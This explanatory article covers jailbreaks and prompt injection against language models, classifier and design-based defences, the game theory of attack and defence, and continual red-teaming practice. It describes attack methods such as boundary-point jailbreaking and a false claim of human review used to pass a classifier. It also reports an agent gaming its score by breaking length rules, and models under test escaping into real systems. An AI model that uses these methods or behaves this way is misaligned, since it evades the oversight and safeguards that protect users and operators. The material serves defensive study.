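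In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all customers. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it understood the government had learned of a way to get round the safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* quotes Anthropic as calling the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Fable 5 returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work against an attacker who changed the technique. Anthropic also published a draft framework for rating the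 severity of jailbreaks.

### The January 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a replacement that Anthropic built after finding weaknesses in the first system. The old classifiers read requests and replies separately, which let attackers spread harmful meaning across the two so that neither looked dangerous alone. Two of these attacks also made the model less capable, cutting Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of advanced science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. But the difference between them suggested that attackers could find others that did less damage.

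The new system first runs a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside Claude as it processes the conversation, much as the day-and-night classifier adds up weighted pixels. Because Claude has already computed those numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that evaluates the request and the reply together, and a combination of both scores determines whether the system blocks the exchange. The two tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than separately.

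Cunningham and colleagues compared it with their own reconstruction of the older system:

| | Older system | January 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost, relative to the older system | 100% | 3.5% |
| Share of production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Attempts by testers | 695,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious vulnerabilities found | 13 | 1 |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Anthropic reports that the new system needs about 1% more computing and refuses 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, compared with the original 0.38%. Much of that improvement seems to have come before the new design, since the reconstructed older system in the table already refused only 0.073%.

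Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the new system and found no universal jailbreak. At the older system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, testers would still have roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none in a system no more robust than the older one. The result is encouraging but doesn't settle how much more robust the new system is.

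A reward programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence of a robust defence than it may seem. Cunningham and colleagues report that the same kind of programme found none in an intermediate two-stage version, but that expert testers outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

An automated attack has since beaten Constitutional Classifiers as well. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports universal jailbreaks found by a program whose only feedback was whether the classifier had blocked each input. On harmful questions not used in the search, the jailbreaks raised the average score for detailed answers from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with some further prompting. The search took about 660,000 queries and cost roughly $330. The attack also beat the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's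 GPT-5, taking about 800,000 queries and costing $210. UK AISI describes the Anthropic defence it attacked as the one tested for 3,700 hours in the 2025 challenge, so the result may not apply to the January 2026 version.

The low price doesn't reflect most of the difficulty. The institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with help. The institute's accounts were also exempt from bans, while an ordinary user who triggered a classifier so often would probably lose access. UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a classifier that judges one conversation at a time can't detect a search in progress. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added measures against this attack.

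### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

All these defences depend on a model or classifier recognising an attack. Another way to defend against prompt injection is to assume that some attacks will go unrecognised and limit what they can do. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) took this approach with CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a sales report to a client whose address is in some meeting notes. An ordinary agent reads the notes and then decides what to do next, so an instruction hidden in them can change its plan. CaMeL separates the planning from the reading:

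1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the address in the notes, then send the report to it.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address. It has no access to tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks this record against security rules that people have written.

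An instruction in the notes to delete the user's files has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the notes cannot add one. The attacker could still replace the client's address with another. The record would show that the address came from a document that outsiders can edit, so a rule could block the email or require the user's approval.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar defences out of their search because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. They warn that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The hardest tasks for CaMeL are those where the plan depends on what the agent reads, such as "do whatever this email asks".

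The guarantee also covers only actions. A hidden instruction can still make the second model write a misleading summary, and the user may act on it. If the rules require approval too often, users may start to click "yes" without reading. CaMeL doesn't address jailbreaks, since it trusts the user's request.

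## Why do new variants keep appearing?

New attacks on AI models keep appearing partly because attackers usually move second. A developer has to settle on a defence before releasing it, and an attacker can then study it and choose whatever works best against it. Fixing one weakness also usually leaves others open, and small changes to an attack take little effort. New products give attackers new ways in, and researchers earn credit for publishing new methods.

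### Who moves first

Suppose there are two defences and two attacks. Each attack beats one defence 90% of the time and the other only 10% of the time:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 90% | 10% |
| Defence B | 10% | 90% |

If the developer commits to a defence first, the attacker picks the attack that beats it and succeeds 90% of the time. In a static test, the developer already knows the attack and can pick the defence that stops it, so the attack succeeds only 10% of the time. The attacks and defences are the same in both cases, so the 80-point difference comes entirely from who chooses first.

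The general rule is known as the min-max inequality:

max over attacks of [ min over defences of s ] ≤ min over defences of [ max over attacks of s ]

Here s is the attack success rate. On the left, the attacker commits first and the developer picks the defence that makes s smallest. On the right, the developer commits first and the attacker picks the attack that makes s largest. In the example, the left side is 10% and the right side is 90%. The inequality holds for any set of attacks and defences because whoever moves second can ignore the opponent's choice, so knowing it is never a disadvantage.

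The same gap appears with real defences. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five kept the success rate of a fixed set of attacks close to zero, but adaptive attacks got through all of those five except Progent. System-level defences, which limit what an agent can do, as CaMeL does, generally held up best.

A developer can do better by picking one of the two defences at random for each request, with equal probability. Either attack then succeeds half the time, because 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. An attacker who picks between the attacks in the same way can guarantee that 50% whatever the developer does, so neither side gains by moving second. Game theorists call this a mixed Nash equilibrium, because both sides choose at random and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

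Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that randomising closes the gap for classifiers in general, under mild assumptions. In their example, half the inputs sit at 0 on a line and belong to one class, while the rest are split evenly between −1 and +1 and belong to the other. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. Two simple classifiers each misclassify 25% of unaltered inputs and 100% of attacked ones. Choosing between them at random reduces the error under attack to 75%, because an input at 0 fools one classifier when moved left and the other when moved right. If the attacker always moved these inputs the same way, a developer who knew this could reduce the error to 50%.

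When the list of attacks and defences is finite, a computer can find the best random mix. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) puts the list in a table like the one above and finds the mix by linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

But these calculations count one attempt per input, and real attackers can try again. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who keeps submitting the same picture. If a randomised classifier labels it correctly with probability p each time, the chance that it does so N times in a row is p^N. With p = 0.9 and 20 attempts, that chance is 12%, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 88%. A classifier without randomness gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the picture doesn't help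 the attacker.

Lucas and colleagues called this the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. They measured it by testing randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10 images. As the number of attempts rose, the defence's accuracy fell below that of a version that used the same noise every time.

If the developer in the example picks one defence at random and keeps it, the attacker can probe the system to find out which one it is, and the success rate returns to 90%. Randomness therefore helps most when the attacker can make only a few attempts or when each attempt is expensive.

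### An open-ended list of attacks

The 50% in the example also depends on having only two attacks. If somebody invents a third that beats either defence 80% of the time, the random mix loses 80% of the time too. The budget for small changes to images at least determines which attacks are possible, even though there are far too many to list, but text usually has no such limit.

Athalye and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Many patches withstand only existing ones. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to defenders' instructions, which cut attackers' wins across six scenarios from 110 of 270 battles to 70, leaving nearly two-thirds of the wins.

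Different attackers also find different weaknesses. Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacker models and got 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker found, though this took three times as many battles. If a developer tests a model with one attacker and fixes everything it finds, the model will probably still be vulnerable to the others.

New uses of AI also create new targets. Once a chatbot can browse the web, for example, many people besides its user can try to influence it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions site owners and contributors as well as outside adversaries. In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported its first sighting of a prompt injection meant to get an advert past an AI reviewer. Nobody had a reason to try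 this before companies used AI to review adverts.

### Credit for new attacks

Academic researchers have their own reasons to produce new methods. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty published defences of image classifiers to be ineffective. Academics typically don't regard breaking one more defence as a research contribution, so researchers who publish attacks tend to look for a new kind of failure that affects many defences at once.

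A new attack also has to look better than the old ones. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) observe in *AttackBench* that each new gradient attack on images is reported to outperform its predecessors, but that the comparisons differ in experimental set-up, settings and number of calls to the target model. These differences can unfairly favour one attack, so a long list of variants doesn't mean that attacks have improved at every step. AttackBench tests attacks under the same conditions.

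*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two good reasons for research in this field: studying real security vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding. Rando, Zhang and colleagues want each paper to state which purpose it serves, because the two need different standards. An attack that exposes a clear and immediate danger can be valuable even if nobody can measure the harm precisely, whereas a scientific study needs a well-defined problem.

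### Problems without clear answers

Rando and colleagues argue that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since it moved from image classifiers to language models. They warn that another decade of work may produce little progress.

Whether a chatbot's reply is harmful is partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether an image classifier gave the wrong label. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. For example, a user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it will get a harmful reply but learn nothing new.

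Harm has no mathematical definition, so an attacker's program can only optimise a proxy for it. Developers also lack a precise definition of safety, so they can't prove that a model is safe. Instead, they train it on known attacks or add filters, and nobody can calculate how much protection these give.

A language model that judges whether replies are harmful can be wrong, and an attack may fool both the judge and the target. A defence can also score better because it resembles the judge. If a developer used the judge itself as a filter and blocked every reply it flagged, the defence would get a perfect score even if many harmful replies still got through. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes it hard for other researchers to repeat a test. These problems make it difficult to show that a new variant adds nothing to the existing ones.

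Rando and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers are less pessimistic. Some say the problems are messier because the field now works on real security instead of toy examples. Others think jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler to prevent than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid certain behaviour in every context, whereas an image classifier must still be able to give every label when it is correct.

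Part of the argument is also out of date. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that people still found better attacks on language models than programs did. Automated attacks have since improved considerably, though mostly on tasks where a program can check whether the attack worked.

### Agents that write attack algorithms

One such task is lowering a token-forcing loss, and AI agents can now invent new ways to do it. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave coding agents a library of 33 published attacks, their results, and a program that scored any new attack using a fixed amount of computing. The agents studied the results, wrote a new algorithm, tested it, and repeated the process largely without human help. The algorithms they wrote then produced the attack strings, and all of these algorithms required white-box access to the target.

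The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and Panfilov and colleagues tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. For this test, the agents had practised on three smaller, unrelated models, which they tried to make output random strings of tokens. The table shows the share of test cases in which the best attack succeeded:

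| Target | Version of the study | Best existing method | Best method written by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Earlier | 10% or less | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Updated | 48% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | Earlier | 56% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | Updated | 82% | 100% |

The 80% figure is rough because it represents 32 of only 40 requests. It is also the best result from a run of 100 algorithms, which inflates it a little. But a second, independent run reached 75%, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. The result on Meta-SecAlign is less alarming than it looks, because the attack only had to make the model output one chosen word in 50 harmless tasks, and getting an agent to send money or delete files would be harder.

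Existing methods did much better in the updated version, and on Meta-SecAlign the agents' lead shrank from 44 points to 18. The 82% came from an existing method whose settings Panfilov and colleagues had tuned automatically. In another test, similar tuning alone cut the loss of the strongest existing method from 3.78 to 1.70. The team therefore warns that researchers who compare a new attack with untuned older ones may overstate how new it is.

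Most of the agents' gains came from recombining parts of existing attacks and adjusting their settings. One run produced 124 versions, and 46 variants of a single design differed only in their settings. New ideas were rare and mostly concerned what to do when a search gets stuck. Recombination still achieved more than tuning alone. The agent beat the best automatically tuned method with its sixth experiment, and its 82nd version had a loss about ten times lower.

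The agents did much worse without the library. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with all 33 attacks, but only 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. Both agents still had internet access, which Opus used to find and apply one published method. Each attack that researchers publish therefore gives agents more parts to combine.

Some of the new versions weren't improvements. After Claude ran out of real improvements in the first safeguard run, it began to game the score, for instance by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed and by trying many random starting points. These changes lowered the loss on the practice request but did not help on new requests.

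Developers can use the same process to test their own models. Panfilov and colleagues argue that any new defence should, at a minimum, withstand it.

Agents have found it harder to break an unfamiliar defence from its code. *AutoAdvExBench* tests this on 75 defences of image classifiers. Of these, 51 use researchers' own code, and 24 are simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent breaks a defence if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half of its normal level. The first two rows below come from March 2025 and the last two from the version that Carlini and colleagues presented that July:

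| Attacker | Real defences broken | Exercise defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The low scores on real defences reflect the agents' limited programming ability more than the strength of the defences. In the March tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the form an attack needs, obtained usable gradients for 22, and broke 11. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Coding agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

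### Do real attackers use these methods?

There is little public evidence that criminals use gradients to attack AI systems. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that criminals mostly use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial attacks.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been unsure about in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Among a small number of the others, they found tricks known for decades. Vassilev and colleagues describe phishing pages that appear to come from this study, although they report fewer uncertain samples.

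A 2021 contest also showed that ordinary expertise can be enough to evade a model. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

A deployed product can also make an attacker's search difficult. Facebook's spam filter had several layers, and the first blocked large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The result of each attempt depended on several layers and didn't appear immediately, so an attacker couldn't easily tell which change had helped.

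None of this proves that attackers never use gradients. Unnoticed attacks don't appear in incident databases, and victims may not know how the attacker found a successful input. Apruzzese and colleagues ended a 2023 presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an adversarial attack. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites the same 9,000 pages as evidence that real attackers are turning to adversarial methods, but says these attackers use their expertise in phishing rather than the techniques usual in research. It also says the pages evaded the detector, although the detector had only been uncertain about them and passed them to experts.

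Real attackers may use optimisation even if they don't compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who searches by making random changes, as in the 2004 attack on a spam filter.

Most evidence from 2026 suggests that attackers use simple methods. In May, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeated that there was no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors. Outsiders usually can't see a detector's weights or query it, so the most practical attacks alter traffic without feedback from the detector.

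Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google looked for prompt injections on the public web, using a collection of 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Google found a rise in malicious attempts but rated their sophistication as relatively low, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. Some pages told AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google thought the instruction was unlikely to work and that most of the injections it found were experiments or pranks by individual website authors, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

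But Google searched for known attacks, and the security company Forcepoint, which published a similar report the same week, looked for familiar phrases. Neither method would reliably find text produced by an optimiser. Google also left out social media. The reports are good evidence that crude attacks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

Crude attacks may also be common because they still work. If developers learn to block them, attackers will have more reason to run optimisation-driven searches.

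### When an attack no longer pays

The contest need not go on for ever, because attackers have costs too. Apruzzese and colleagues assume that any attack will succeed given enough resources. A defence therefore doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it makes attacks cost more than they bring in. For an attacker who wants money, an attempt is worth making only if

chance of success × gain from a success > cost of an attempt

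Suppose a stolen account is worth $50 and each attempt costs $1. If 10% of attempts succeed, each brings in $5 on average. If a defence cuts the success rate to 1%, the average falls to 50 cents and the attacker loses money. The attack still works one time in a hundred, so a researcher could truthfully report that the defence can be broken.

Quick patches can also make attacks unprofitable, even if they leave the general weakness in place. If finding a new jailbreak costs $2,000 and each use brings in $20, the attacker needs 100 uses to break even. A provider that blocks the jailbreak after 50 uses leaves the attacker $1,000 short. Another variant surely exists, but the attacker would have to pay to find it too.

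This reasoning applies less to attackers who don't need a profit, such as a government or somebody trying to build a weapon. Automation can also lower the cost of an attack. The agents in the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, although most of their attempts on real defences failed. Once someone publishes a working method, others can use it without paying to find it.

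Researchers have rarely measured these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's own labour. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend including both. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. A company that mainly faces ordinary fraud could reasonably keep a cheap filter that fails against white-box attacks.

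## What does continual red-teaming of an AI system involve?

Continual red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission, fixing the weaknesses found, and repeating the process when the system or the known attacks change. It has a different purpose from penetration testing or running a benchmark, though people often confuse it with them.

A hypothetical company with 200 employees uses an office assistant that runs on another company's language model. The assistant reads incoming email, searches a shared drive, sends replies and books meetings.

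- **Red-teaming the model** means trying to make the model itself misbehave, for instance by finding an email with hidden instructions that it follows.
- **A penetration test** covers the whole application, including its tools, data stores, permissions and accounts. Testers might find that the assistant searches the drive with an administrator's account, so any employee can ask it for payroll files that they couldn't open themselves. This takes no jailbreak or prompt injection, and a better model wouldn't fix it.
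- **A fixed benchmark** runs the same stored attacks every time, say 500 emails. It lets the company compare this month's version with last month's, but it shows little about attacks outside the 500.

The assistant needs all three, because the worst failures usually combine a model that obeys the wrong person with permissions that let it do damage. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives a real example of a risk outside the model. Some vetted customers can use Claude without the classifiers that block help with weapons, so an attacker who stole one of their access keys wouldn't need a jailbreak. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys, and for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

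### One cycle on the office assistant

The work starts with written permission. The company's head of IT signs a document that lists the accounts to attack, the dates, anything the testers must leave alone, and whom to call if something goes wrong. The company can authorise attacks on its own assistant, but not on its email provider's servers. The testers get a copy of the assistant with made-up mailboxes and a made-up payroll file, which contains a unique number so that anyone can check later whether it leaked. The testers also have to confirm that the copy is sealed off. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models under test had broken into three organisations' real systems through an internet connection that nobody knew was open. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had reported that its own models had escaped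 a test environment and reached the AI platform Hugging Face.

Next, the team writes a threat model. The attacker here is an outsider who can email any employee, has no account, sees only the assistant's replies, and wants the payroll file. The team would write a separate threat model for a curious employee.

The choice of threat model limits what red-teaming results can show. Anthropic focuses on weapon builders who need many answers, so its safeguards report provisionally leaves shorter exchanges out of its main analysis. Its results are therefore weak evidence about an attacker who needs only one answer.

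The testers then list the routes by which an outsider's text can reach the assistant and the actions the assistant can take. The text can arrive in the body of an email, an attachment, a meeting invitation or a shared document, and the assistant can search, send and book. That makes 12 combinations of route and action, and a team that tested only email bodies would cover three of them.

During the attack, the testers start with known methods and adjust them based on the assistant's responses. They record the exact input, the model version and every action the assistant takes. Suppose they send 400 emails, and 12 get the assistant to include the secret number in a reply to the outside sender. Models can respond differently to the same input, so the testers send each of the 12 another 20 times. One email works 15 times out of 20, while another never works again.

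The team grades each finding by how much damage it could do and how easily an attacker could repeat it. The payroll leak gets the highest grade, even though only 3% of emails caused it, because private data leaves the company without any employee clicking anything. An email that spoils a summary 60% of the time gets a lower grade.

The report lists each finding with its input, model version, logs, grade and a suggested repair. It should state "12 of 400 emails" as well as "3%", so readers can tell how large the test was.

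Engineers could then quickly block the wording of the 12 emails, but an attacker can reword them. A better fix is to require an employee's approval before the assistant sends anything to an outside address. Like CaMeL's security rules, this limits the damage even when the model fails to detect an attack.

In the retest, the original 12 emails all fail. The testers adapt again, and 2 of 200 new emails get the number into a meeting invitation to an outsider, because the engineers added the approval step only to email. The engineers extend the approval step to invitations, and the testers try again. They also give the assistant 100 ordinary tasks to check that it still does its job.

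Finally, the team adds the 14 successful emails to a regression set, a collection of old attacks that software reruns after every change. The team also adds harmless emails that look similar, so that a filter that blocks everything will fail. This static test is useful for catching old faults that return but not for finding new ones.

### OWASP's eight phases

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides the work into eight phases. They match the office assistant's cycle fairly closely:

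| OWASP phase | Step in the office assistant's cycle |
|---|---|
| Planning | Permission, scope and threat model |
| Reconnaissance | No separate step |
| Attack surface mapping | List of inputs and tools |
| Exploitation | Attack emails |
| Persistence | Missing |
| Impact assessment | Severity grade |
| Reporting | Report |
| Remediation | Repair, retest and regression set |

The most important omission in testing is attacks whose effects persist. Suppose an AI assistant keeps notes about people who write to a company. An email on Monday could plant a false note that still affects replies on Friday, after someone has deleted the email. Testers often reset a system between attempts to keep the results independent, but doing so here would hide the problem.

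NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase of the July draft in more detail. In reconnaissance, for example, testers may work out which family of models a system uses from how it refuses unsafe requests. The persistence phase also covers escalation, which means pushing the system into actions it should be unable to take. In remediation, the team pairs each confirmed attack with a rule for detecting it and adds successful attacks to the automatic tests that run when developers change the software.

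The draft's measures include the attack success rate and pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts works). They also include a detector's recall (the share of real attacks it catches) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs it flags).

NeuralTrust isn't a neutral reviewer, since the draft's appendix features one of its jailbreak techniques. But the basic order of work is uncontroversial. OWASP's separate guide, *AI security testing*, also starts with scope, then covers threats and attack scenarios, and then moves to testing and risk assessment.

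### Who does the testing, and with what access

A company's own red team can usually see the code, logs and earlier findings, and can test a change before release. But its members may share the designers' assumptions, which is one reason to bring in outsiders. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes an alliance through which Microsoft works with universities, researchers and regional experts.

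Contractors can get nearly as much access as employees if they accept restrictions. Gray Swan runs private contests for leading AI companies, sometimes on models without their safeguards, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Gray Swan vets the participants, who sign nondisclosure agreements.

In a bug bounty, a company pays anyone who reports a qualifying flaw. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes a bounty of $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak that got past its weapons classifiers, paying more for those that worked on more questions and produced better answers. If a skilled tester needs 50 hours to find one, the top payment comes to $520 an hour. Anthropic also planned to run its monitoring software on bounty participants to test how well it detected people who had got past the classifiers.

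Government institutes can get much deeper access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work with UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic gave them:

- prototypes of its classifiers before release
- versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected
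- documents on how the safeguards worked, including known weaknesses
- the classifiers' scores while they tested

Red-teamers testing Anthropic's safeguards could first develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against progressively stronger protection. They could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a person had reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched this weakness. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised the whole exchange. Anthropic responded by redesigning the safeguards, because a patch would have left them vulnerable to similar attacks.

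The testers knew far more than an ordinary attacker, so these findings don't show how quickly an outsider would have found the same flaws. The findings are better evidence of the safeguards' weaknesses than of the current risk to the public.

Public contests attract more participants but give them less access. Gray Swan relaunched its Arena on 20 October 2026 with a prompt-injection contest worth $300,000 in prizes, paid for by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants attack protected models in simulated environments, and Gray Swan added new scenarios each week until 2 November. The rules require a person to supervise any AI agent in the contest, and contestants who ignore a misbehaving agent can be banned.

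Red-teaming has become harder since the first Arena opened in September 2024. Fredrikson told Kahn that skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day at that time, and that the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking AI agents takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. Any drop in successful attacks from one contest to the next may therefore partly reflect a smaller pool of skilled attackers.

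Anthropic regards bounties and expert teams as complementary. Bounties produce many varied reports, while specialists can find subtle flaws that take deep knowledge of the system to spot. Anthropic also reports that long collaborations with specialists, including daily contact in critical periods, uncovered more complex flaws than single evaluations did.

### What a scanner can show

Small companies may not be able to afford any of this, but they can run a free scanner. The best known is probably garak, an open-source program from NVIDIA. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) explains how to point it at a model and run a probe, such as one for prompt injection. The probe sends test inputs, and garak checks the replies for signs of failure.

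If garak reports a failure and a person confirms it, the model has a real weakness. Scans are also practical to repeat after every update. But a clean scan shows only that the chosen probes didn't succeed in that run. A scan with stored probes is a static test, and static tests had made many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked look much stronger than they were.

A scan of the model alone also can't show what the surrounding application would do. The model in the office assistant might respond to an injected email by requesting a search for payroll files, but the damage depends on whether the drive allows the search and whether the result can leave the company. The scan would miss the problem with the administrator's account entirely.

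Scores from different versions of a scanner may not be comparable. If a new version adds harder probes, a model's score can get worse even though the model hasn't changed. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026) dates the latest version of garak, one such scanner, to 16 October.

Among other free tools, Agent Security Index recommends Microsoft's PyRIT for scripting attacks that take several turns of conversation, and Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI, for tests that run automatically whenever developers change an application. The site compares features and licences but hasn't measured how many flaws each tool finds.

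### Why one test is not enough

A test result applies to one version of a system. The developer can update the office assistant's model without the owner doing anything, and the owner may add a tool or give an existing one new permissions. Safeguards can also change in ways that make an earlier result too favourable. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in its 2025 public challenge and had a stricter target for false alarms. The deployed system could therefore have been less robust than the challenge suggested.

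Attacks also improve when the system stays the same. UK AISI and CAISI built a program that refines attacks and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. A finding correctly graded as low severity may therefore deserve a high grade months later. It makes sense to keep records of partly successful attacks and retry them with better tools.

The red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has separate sections on testing before and after release. For the office assistant, it would be sensible to rerun the regression set after every change, and to bring back human testers when the assistant gets a new model, tool or permission, or when someone publishes a relevant new attack. A company with many AI systems also has to decide which to test most often. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* recommends listing them all and rating each by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its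 data and the harm it could do.

### What 3,000 failed attacks show

Suppose testers send the repaired assistant 3,000 attack emails and none works. The true success rate may still be above zero. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that all n attempts fail is

(1 − p)^n

If each attempt had about a 0.1% chance of success, 3,000 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. At any higher rate, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately this bound.

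A rate of 0.1% sounds safe, but an attacker can keep trying:

| Attempts at a 0.1% success rate | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

An attacker could make 1,000 attempts by sending five emails to each of the company's 200 employees. Testers would need about 58,000 failed attacks in a row to be 95% confident that the attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once.

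Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it treats the attempts as independent draws from the same pool. The 3,000 emails might be 100 rewordings of each of 30 ideas. If the rewordings of each idea succeed or fail together, the test produced only 30 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

Attackers also learn from their failures, as they did in Jain and colleagues' battles. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success per email and doubles that chance after every 100 emails. The chance of at least one success in 500 emails is then about 96%, compared with 39% if the chance per email stays at 0.1%.

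An attacker may also think of something the testers missed. The bound covers only emails like those in the test, so a new kind of attack could work more often than the bound allows.

### When the grader is wrong

Reading thousands of replies takes a long time, so testers often use a program or another language model as a grader to decide which attacks worked. Suppose 3 of 3,000 attacks succeed, and the grader misses a fifth of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures. On average it flags about 30 failures and 2.4 successes, so only about 7% of the flagged cases are real successes. Hofer and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-5, where most of the attacks their grader marked as successful had failed.

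People can check 32 flagged cases by hand. Successful attacks that the grader misses are harder to find because nobody reads the thousands of replies it passed. If the grader catches 80% of successful attacks, a test with no flags is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 0.125%, compared with 0.1% for a perfect grader. That figure assumes the grader misses attacks at random. If it can't read a particular language, for example, it may miss every successful attack in that language.

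The office assistant is easier to grade than a chatbot because software can check whether the secret number appeared in an outgoing message. No such check exists for a chatbot's advice. Anthropic's public challenge used a rubric that gave points for specific details and set a pass mark for each question.

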